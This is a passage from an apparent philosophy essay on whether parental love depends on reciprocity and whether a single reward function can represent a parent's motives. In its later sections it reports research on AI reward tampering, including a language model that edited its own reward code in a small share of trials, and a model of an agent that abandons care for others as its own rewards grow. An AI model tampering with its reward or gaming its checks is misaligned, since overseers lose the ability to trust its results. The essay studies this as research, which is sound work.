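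She begins with two court cases. In 1896, the parents of a two-year-old boy sued a railway company in Georgia over his death. They claimed he had been worth two dollars a month to them because he ran errands to the neighbours and amused the baby. The court awarded them only the cost of his burial. In 1979, a New York jury awarded 750,000 dollars to the parents of a three-year-old who had died after treatment at a dental clinic, though nobody thought he had earned anything.

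Adoption changed in the same direction. In the 1870s, families who took in a child often wanted a boy old enough to work, and a mother who couldn't keep her baby had to pay someone to take it. By the 1930s, couples wanted babies, and some paid a thousand dollars or more for one on the black market.

This history counts strongly against the idea that parents' attachment depends on children's earnings, but it is limited as evidence about love. Courts, insurers and reformers wrote most of the records, and a mother in 1870 may have loved her working son just as much as her granddaughter loved a son who went to school. Children also became much less likely to die, and couples had fewer of them, so each child may have received more attention for reasons unrelated to wages. The loss of children's wages also seems to have given parents a reason to have smaller families, so expected returns may help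 explain how many children people have without explaining how parents feel about them.

### Love with no return

In an earlier chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VIII.8), Aristotle argues that friendship consists more in loving than in being loved, and he offers mothers as evidence. Some mothers give their children to others to raise. They still love their children as long as they know how they are doing, and if they can't also be loved in return, they don't ask for it. They seem content to see their children do well, even though the children don't know who they are and so give them nothing that a child owes its mother.

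These mothers get no wages, visits or care in old age, nor even affection, which Plutarch's opponents might have counted as a reward. Their children will probably grow up with the values of whoever raises them, so shared values don't easily explain the mothers' contentment either. Unlike the woman before Solomon, they aren't choosing under the threat of a child's death, so their love shows in how they feel for years afterwards rather than in a single desperate choice.

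A hedonist can still say, as he did of the mother before Solomon, that these mothers want only their own contentment. But then he has given up reciprocity as the explanation, because the contentment doesn't come from anything the child gives back. Aristotle also says only that some mothers are like this. Others may have been heartbroken or glad to be rid of the expense.

The same question arises about parents of children with severe disabilities, even when parent and child are not separated. Gopnik thinks that a mother caring for such a child is among the clearest examples of love because the child can give so little back. She contrasts the social contract, in which independent people trade benefits, with close attachments, which she says don't demand reciprocity even implicitly. Hutcheson likewise asks parents who think they love their children for pleasure, honour or wealth whether this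 explains their affection for "the most infirm, from whom there is least Hope".

Gopnik's example rules out repayment in money or services, but not necessarily in affection. In *Love's Labor* (1999), the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay writes about her daughter Sesha, who can't speak and will always need help with nearly everything. Kittay describes Sesha as loving and joyful, and as giving a great deal to the people around her. A defender of reciprocity could say that Kittay is repaid in smiles and hugs.

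Smiles probably strengthen love. In a small 1992 study, the psychologist Janet Mann observed mothers with premature twins and found that by eight months the mothers were directing more positive behaviour at the healthier twin. She thought mothers had evolved to favour the baby with the better prospects. But the healthier twin may also have been easier to play with, and a mother who plays more with one baby can still love both.

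A child who can no longer respond can't return even affection. The American writer Emily Rapp had a son, Ronan, with Tay-Sachs disease, which destroys the nervous system. He gradually lost his sight and his ability to move, and died before he was three. Rapp knew from his diagnosis that he would never talk to her, go to school or look after her, and she wrote that parents like her have to love a child without any thought of the future. One mother's account can't show how most parents would feel. But if people thought of parental love as half of an exchange, they should find her attitude puzzling, and few do.

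Reciprocity therefore doesn't explain why love starts, since a newborn has given nothing and may never do so. It better explains how strong love is, because parents find it easier to be close to a responsive baby or a helpful son. In some families but not others, it also explains why love lasts. Hutcheson observes that we stop valuing a field once it yields nothing, but don't stop loving a generous friend who has gone bankrupt. Parents can likewise go on loving a daughter who falls ill at forty and can never visit them again.

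### The relationship as a reason

A mother asked why she loves her son may well say, "He's my son." She is unlikely to say that he shares her values or will look after her. In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that the reason for loving someone is one's relationship with them. On his view, loving a person is partly seeing this relationship as worth having for its own sake and as a reason to care about the person for their own sake.

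Kolodny developed this view in opposition to two others, one of which is that we love people for their qualities. If a father loved his daughter for her wit, he ought to love a wittier girl more, and to stop loving his daughter if an accident left her dull. On Kolodny's view, he has no reason to do either, because his reason for loving her is that she is his daughter, and neither the other girl's wit nor the accident changes that. The same point answers the likeness theory, since the short-tempered chess player is the placid girl's father and only the boy's neighbour.

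Harry Frankfurt defends the other view, that love needs no reasons. He says that his children are valuable to him because he loves them, and that his love didn't come from noticing their value. Kolodny replies that love can seem fitting or unfitting, which would make no sense if there were no reasons for it. We think something has gone wrong when a father feels nothing for the son he has brought up, and we would be puzzled, or alarmed, if he felt a father's love for a boy he had once seen on a train.

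On Kolodny's view, a mother's reason for caring about her son is that he is *her* son. This doesn't make her love selfish, because the relationship is only her reason for caring about him, and what she wants is for him to be well. She need not be trying to get or keep a relationship with him. The mothers Aristotle describes gave up nearly all of their relationship with their children and still wanted them to prosper.

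Kolodny's account is best at explaining why parents' love lasts. Looks, opinions and usefulness change, but a woman who has raised a son for twenty years will always have raised him. Whether the account also explains how love starts depends on which relationship gives parents a reason to love. If giving birth or being the genetic father is enough, they have that reason from the baby's first day, but if it comes from living together, it grows over time. The difference matters in the cases of switched babies, where Sophie Serrano had raised Manon for ten years and Ernest Twigg had only a genetic tie to Kimberly Mays. Kolodny returned to the problem in 2010 and treated the importance of the genetic tie as something that needs explaining.

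He says less about why love varies in strength. A father may raise two sons in the same house with equal care and still love one more. The relationships look the same, so the difference probably comes from something else, perhaps how easily the father and that son talk.

A person can also have a reason to love someone without responding to it. The first-time mothers who felt indifferent to their newborns had the same relationship to them as the mothers who felt love at once. If Kolodny is right, the indifferent mothers already had a reason to love their babies. To explain why most of them soon came to love their babies, we would have to look at what happened in the days after the birth.

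## Whether one reward function can represent a parent's motives

Becker's model ranks outcomes for a mother by a single number that covers both her own consumption and her son's. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards and penalties, often similarly assume that a single number can represent goals of every kind. If they are right, one reward function could describe everything a parent wants for her children and herself, but that would not settle whether she wants the reward itself.

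### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. In his version, the score to be maximised is the expected total, so each possible total counts in proportion to its probability. For example, a 70% chance of 10 points and a 30% chance of nothing is worth 7 points.

In 2021 David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues made the stronger claim, in *Reward is Enough*, that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. One of their examples is an agent that gets a point for every round pebble it collects (quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021). To collect more, it might have to learn about tides, make tools and persuade people to help. Similarly, a parent rewarded only for a calm baby might learn to tell one cry from another and to negotiate with a partner about who gets up.

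Sutton's claim matters more for parental love than Silver's because it is about what goals are like, while Silver's is about how agents acquire their abilities.

### Which preferences fit

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a reward function can express. They consider preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

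- Completeness: given any two options, the parent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

Parents may not meet the first of these conditions. A mother might have to choose between moving abroad, where her deaf daughter could go to a better school, and staying near the grandmother her son adores. If she were indifferent, adding a free holiday to one option would decide the matter. If it doesn't, she may not rank the options at all, even as equals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) makes the general point using the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that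 we may be unable to compare, such as happiness and justice. A reward function can't leave such a comparison open, because it gives every option a number.

The economist Mark Machina described a mother who seems to break independence. She has one treat and two children, and she doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Independence implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes can't be better than both. A natural reply is that she also values a fair toss. Histories can include the toss, so a reward function could reward it. This seems right in her case, but if we redescribe the outcomes whenever someone breaks a condition, the conditions no longer rule out anyone's preferences.

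Limits on risk are harder to represent with one reward function. Bowling and colleagues show that someone who maximises one quantity while keeping another within a limit can break both independence and continuity. Suppose a father wants the most enjoyable day he can have without exposing his son to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000. Sailing would give him 10 points of enjoyment at a risk of 2 in 10,000, and a day at home would give him 5 points at no risk, so he prefers to stay at home. He then learns there is an even chance of a storm, which would keep them indoors with no enjoyment and no risk, regardless of his plans. Planning to sail now gives him 5 points on average at a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is within his limit, while planning a day at home gives him 2.5. He now prefers to plan on sailing, which breaks independence because the storm would affect both plans equally.

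One might say this father is mistaken about what he wants. Bowling and colleagues answer worries about human irrationality in a similar way, by distinguishing people's goals from what they do to pursue them. That distinction is fair, but it means we can't find a parent's reward function just by watching her choices. We would also need to know which choices were mistakes.

### A parent who accepts no risk

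A mother might like to sleep well but accept no amount of comfort in exchange for any added risk to her baby. She prefers A, in which the baby lives and she sleeps well, to B, in which the baby lives and she sleeps badly, and she prefers B to C, in which the baby dies. Continuity then requires some probability *p* at which she is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C with probability 1 − *p*. No such *p* exists, because she refuses the gamble for any *p* below 1, and if *p* is exactly 1 she is certain of A, which she prefers to B.

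We can see the difficulty by trying to give her numbers. Let the baby's life be worth *v* points to her and a good night's sleep *s* points. She breaks even when the risk to the baby is

*s* / (*v* + *s*).

If sleep is worth 1 point and the baby's life 99, a mother maximizing her points would accept a risk to the baby of up to 1 in 100 in order to sleep. If the baby's life is worth 999,999 points, she would accept up to one in a million. The acceptable risk stays above zero however large we make *v*, the value of the baby's life, so no reward function fits a mother who would accept none. Two numbers could represent her motives if she always compared the baby's chance of survival first and considered her sleep only to break a tie. Philosophers and economists call this a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the next. Vamplew and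 colleagues give it as an example of something a single number can't represent.

Real parents hardly ever follow this ordering. Checking the baby's breathing once more would nearly always reduce the risk by some tiny amount, so a mother who followed it would almost never reach the tie that allowed her to sleep. But parents do sleep, and they accept the risk of driving their children to visit friends they could have telephoned.

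What parents say can differ from what they do. In 1987 Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber asked shoppers about a cheaper insecticide that would slightly raise the number of poisonings, including poisonings of children. Most said they wouldn't buy it at any price. But anyone who keeps insecticide in the house has already accepted some risk of poisoning in return for fewer insects. Perhaps people refuse because they would feel ashamed to openly trade a child's safety for money, whereas nobody describes the choice that way when they buy the ordinary bottle.

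So a very large but finite value for the child's life describes most parents better than a refusal to trade it for anything. Some parents may instead ignore risks that seem too small to consider, but doing so can lead to reversals like the sailing father's.

### Promises and taking turns

The four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on a parent's entire past. We can then define the reward for each new event as the difference it makes to the value of the whole history. But researchers usually want a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the latest experience. For this Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. If *t* is an event, *h* the history that follows it and *u* the value of a history, then the condition allows us to write

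*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*),

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the event and γ(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1. An earlier event can therefore reduce the difference in value between two later histories, but it can't reverse which is better.

A promise can reverse which of two outings is better. If a mother promised her son this morning that they would go to the zoo, an afternoon at the zoo is better than one at the pool, but the pool is better if she promised him that instead. A reward function that depends only on the latest event cannot represent this.

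Fairness between children causes a similar problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markov reward functions can't express some tasks. In one example, an agent must take a different action in each of two situations, but either action can go with either situation. A father with time for one bedtime story a night might similarly be happy to read to Ana on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, or the other way round, but not to the same child twice. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be his rewards for reading to Ana on Monday and on Tuesday, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ his rewards for reading to Ben.

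| Schedule | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | *a*₁ + *b*₂ |
| Ben, then Ana | *b*₁ + *a*₂ |
| Ana both nights | *a*₁ + *a*₂ |
| Ben both nights | *b*₁ + *b*₂ |

The scores of the two fair schedules add up to *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *b*₁ + *b*₂, and so do the scores of the two unfair ones. No choice of numbers can therefore make both fair schedules score higher than both unfair ones.

Such tasks are easy to find. When Abel, Dabney and their colleagues picked sets of acceptable behaviour at random in small simulated environments, they nearly always found some that no Markov reward could express. But the problem is easy to fix for the father, and for the mother who made a promise. If what the father observes on Tuesday includes whom he read to on Monday, the reward can depend on that. What a reward can express is still limited by how much of the past it takes into account, and parents remember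 a good deal.

Another of their examples is harder to repair. If two ways of behaving differ only in a situation that never arises, they get the same total reward. Suppose two mothers live identical lives with their children, but one would run onto the ice if her child fell through and the other would stay on the shore. If neither child ever goes near ice, no reward function can rank the first mother's life above the second's. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that goals concern only what actually happens. That assumption is sensible for designing a robot, but a parent's readiness to act in an emergency that never comes is surely part of her love.

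### One reward or several

Vamplew and colleagues argue that people and animals have several rewards that can't be reduced to one. They accept that natural selection has a single objective, reproduction. But it has produced animals that pursue food, water, relief from pain and contact with their young. These needs work on different timescales, since an animal has to respond to a burn immediately but can go hours without eating.

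They also report that areas near the front of the brain seem to value different goods on something like a common scale, but the weight given to each good changes with circumstances, so food counts for more when the animal is hungry. This is good evidence against a fixed set of weights but weaker evidence against the reward hypothesis, because a reward function can take hunger into account when it assigns a value to a meal.

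Their mathematical argument is about adding goals together. Suppose a mother can stay at home, work full-time or work part-time, and these options score 10, 0 and 4 for her child's good and 0, 10 and 4 for her career. If she weights her child's good by *w* and her career by 1 − *w*, staying at home scores 10*w* and full-time work scores 10(1 − *w*). One of these is always at least 5, while part-time work always scores 4, so part-time work never has the highest weighted sum. Yet a mother who didn't want either side of her life to go very badly would choose it. One number can still represent that choice if we score each option by the lower of its two values.

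Keeping the goals separate also makes it faster to change priorities. A mother who knows how each option affects her son and how it affects her career can reweigh the two on the day he falls ill. A program that had learned only the combined totals would have to learn new ones.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that several Markov rewards can together pick out any set of fixed behaviours. Two are enough for the father who has time for one story a night. One counts the stories he reads to Ana, the other counts the stories he reads to Ben, and he accepts any schedule in which both counts are at least one. Bowling and colleagues reply that gaining this extra power means breaking at least one of their conditions.

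But we can't tell whether a parent's love is selfish by counting the rewards. A hedonistic father could have separate rewards for pride, relief and cuddles, all of which are his own pleasures, while a devoted father could have just one, which depends only on how his daughter is doing.

### Why a fitted score is not an aim

If a father's preferences meet all five conditions, the efficient procedure that Bowling and colleagues describe can build his reward function from them. That function only records what he prefers, so the high number for his daughter's recovery reflects his wish for it and isn't the reason he has that wish.

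A reward function can represent a parent's motives even if the parent receives nothing. Bowling and colleagues distinguish rewards that can be worked out from the agent's own observations from rewards assigned by someone who may observe more. Suppose a father's daughter is seriously ill and her doctors are hiding it from him. A reward that depends only on what he sees and hears would be as high as if she were well. One that depends on her actual health would be low, and a father who cares about her would want to know the truth, much as he might refuse the experience machine. The formal theory allows either kind of reward, so we can't use it to decide between hedonist and altruist accounts of his motives.

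### Gopnik on adding up utilities

Gopnik doubts that even a well-chosen reward function would capture care. She argues that a carer's self expands to give priority to another person's values and interests, which is more than adding that person's goals to the carer's own "utilities", the economist's word for the scores such a function assigns. She reasons that carers help with goals that conflict with their own, as when an atheist drives his daughter to church.

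The best reply is that one reward function can represent conflicting motives by adding them together. Suppose a father hates the idea of his daughter joining the navy. Her leaving would lower his reward by 5 points, but by her own standards it is worth 20 points to her, and he gives her goals half the weight of his own. Helping her go is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 points to him, so he helps. The function represents her goal and his own as separate terms with opposite signs, so he can help her without sharing her goal or confusing it with his own.

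This answers the reason Gopnik gives, but a difficulty remains for parents of young children. A newborn has no ambitions for her father to add to his own. We could reward him for how well she achieves whatever goals she later has, but then he would get the most reward by raising her to want only things that are easy to get, such as sweets and television, which a loving father wouldn't do. The mathematics allows us to change the function again so that it also rewards her becoming someone who chooses well for herself, but we would be making that change because we already understand what good care is.

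Gopnik also thinks that caring for a child produces love, so the reward function that describes a mother on the day of birth may not describe her a year later. A defender of the single function can let the weight on the child's welfare increase with the care the mother has given. That would describe the change correctly but would not explain why care has this effect.

### The pill

Offering a father either an electrode or a cure for his sick daughter would show whether he wants reward or wants her to be well. A similar choice with numbers also covers a parent who wants both. Suppose a boy is dangerously ill. If his mother looks after him, he has a 0.9 chance of recovering and she gets a reward signal of 0.6, because the work is satisfying but exhausting. If she takes a pill instead, she gets a signal of 1.0, but the pill makes her neglect him and his chance of recovering is only 0.1. She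 knows all this when she chooses.

| What the mother values | Looking after him | Taking the pill | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her signal | 0.6 | 1.0 | Takes the pill |
| Only her son's recovery | 0.9 | 0.1 | Looks after him |
| Both, with equal weight | 1.5 | 1.1 | Looks after him |

If she gives her son's recovery *k* times the weight of her signal, she looks after him when 0.9*k* + 0.6 is greater than 0.1*k* + 1.0, that is, when *k* is above 0.5. A mother who cares about both might therefore take the pill if she cares only a little about her son.

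All these mothers maximise a reward function in the formal sense, but they differ in what the reward depends on. Without the pill, we might never notice the difference, because every mother in the table would look after her child if the only alternative were to neglect him and feel guilty, with a signal of 0.2.

### Reward tampering

Researchers use the term "reward tampering" for an agent's interference with whatever produces its reward. The mother who takes the pill is a human example. Tampering differs from exploiting a poor measure. A father might judge his daughter's happiness by her smiles and give her sweets all day to get them. He still has to make her smile, which he wouldn't need to do if he took the pill.

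Tom Everitt and his colleagues have studied agents that judge possible futures by their current reward function. Such an agent has little reason to switch to a function that is easier to satisfy, because the result is usually bad by its current standard. The mother reasons this way when she refuses the pill because her son would probably die. But this reasoning protects the boy only if her current reward function is about him. If it is about her own reward signal, taking the pill is an excellent choice by her current standard.

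Alex Turner argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent can learn from reward without wanting reward in this way. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Such an agent would choose the reward for eating pizza without eating any over eating pizza without the reward. By this definition, a mother who reliably chose the pill would be a reward optimizer even if she never thought about reward as such. Turner thinks training by reward will not usually make an agent mainly value reward.

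His argument depends on how reward works during training. In the simplest methods, after each action,

*change to the program* = *step size* × *reward* × *the adjustment that makes that action more likely*.

The reward determines how much the program changes, but the program may never perceive the reward. Suppose a mother learned in this way and had looked after her son hundreds of times without ever encountering the pill. Her learning would have strengthened caring for him and the thoughts that led to it, but not taking pills. If she tried the pill once, the signal of 1.0 would strengthen pill-taking more than the 0.6 from an evening of care strengthens caring for her son, so a mother who loves her son has a good reason never to try it.

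In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without learning a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online in response to the essay, mentions the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of learning methods. The objection is strongest for programs that plan. A program that predicts how much reward each plan will bring, and follows the one that will bring the most, would choose the pill as soon as it learned what the pill does, without having to try it.

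People plan too, so Turner's argument doesn't show that parents would refuse the pill. A mother can read the label and predict how she would feel, but she can also predict what would happen to her son. We can't tell which prediction decides her choice just from knowing that she plans.

In 2024 Carson Denison and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model on tasks where cheating earned reward, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed the code in its own favour in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without the training in cheating never did. This is a little evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's view, because it shows that some agents will tamper with their reward when they get the chance. But the tampering depended on what the model's earlier training had strengthened, as Turner would expect.

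*Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the state an agent is trying to bring about from the measure by which it learns how well it is doing. Once a program's training has ended, it only pursues the target. People keep learning while they act, so both are at work in them at the same time. A mother may be trying to get her son well while her satisfaction keeps adjusting how much she cares, as a reinforcement hedonist would expect. It would not be surprising if she confused the target with the measure when describing her motives.

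### Rewards shaped by selection and by caregivers

If reward strengthens a parent's concern, we can ask why looking after a child is rewarding. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto simulated how selection might choose a reward function. They gave learning agents different reward functions, ran each agent for a simulated lifetime, and measured its fitness separately from its reward. They defined the best reward function as the one whose agents were fittest.

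The reward function that worked best often differed from the fitness standard. In one simulated world, fitness depended only on how much of the time an agent was not hungry. Food was in one place and water in another, and the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Agents did best with a reward function that also made thirst unpleasant, although thirst affected fitness only by preventing them from eating. They had limited time to learn, and the extra reward helped them learn sooner that they needed to drink.

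A reward based on a parent's number of grandchildren would be even worse for learning, because it would come decades too late. A reward for calming a crying baby comes within minutes. So selection for reproduction could favour rewards that depend on the baby's state and not on the number of descendants. The pill raises the question of whether a parent with such a reward ends up wanting the baby to be calm or wanting the reward.

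Parents may also have learned part of what they find rewarding from the people who raised them. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models how this could happen. An agent moves around a small grid containing a green square. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward, and a caregiver gives it 0.4 points when it reaches the square. A route of four steps is therefore worth 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 points, ignoring a small discount for delay. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. The agent now loses 0.18 points by taking the same route, so it does better to stay where it is. An ordinary learning agent soon stopped going to the square.

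Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards while she was there. The agent then maximised the total of

*U* = *R*ₑ + *P R*ₛ + (1 − *P*) *R*ᵢ,

where *R*ₑ is the cost of moving, *R*ₛ the caregiver's reward and *R*ᵢ the predicted reward. *P* is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after she has gone. This agent kept going to the square without her. It also went on learning in grids with more obstacles than it had met before, and did about as well there as an agent that still received the caregiver's real rewards. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the square, and the agent learned to move a boulder out of that player's way.

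The model shows how a girl praised for being gentle with her brother could still be gentle with her own children thirty years later, when nobody is there to praise her, but not that she would be gentle for their sake. When the second network had only a twelfth of the usual training data, the agent found loops that earned plenty of predicted reward without reaching the square. Training had made it follow its inner reward even where that reward no longer matched what the caregiver wanted. A mother who had only learned to seek an inner feeling of approval might fail her children in a similar way, by doing whatever made her feel like a good mother.

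The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has proposed since August 2025 that we should give AI systems "maternal instincts" so that they care about people more than about themselves. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called this the wrong framing and said that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a preprint dated November 2026, asks when an agent would keep caring for others as its own rewards grew. In Balogh's simulated world, an agent can bring water to thirsty people or work on a task of its own. If it earns 3 points of thanks for helping and loses *c* points for letting someone go thirsty, it prefers its own task once that task earns it more than 3 + *c* points. A penalty of 1,000 therefore fails when the task earns more than 1,003, and no finite penalty is enough if the agent's own rewards can grow without limit.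 If those rewards always lie between −*M* and *M*, any penalty above 2*M* is enough. Balogh's solution is to rule out harmful actions before the agent compares its rewards, which gives other people's safety the same strict priority that the sleepless mother gives her baby's. Harm in this world depends on what happens to the thirsty person, not on whether the agent receives thanks. Balogh has no general result on whether an agent that could remove this rule would choose to keep it. A human parent's comforts are limited, so a large but finite concern for her child could outweigh them all.
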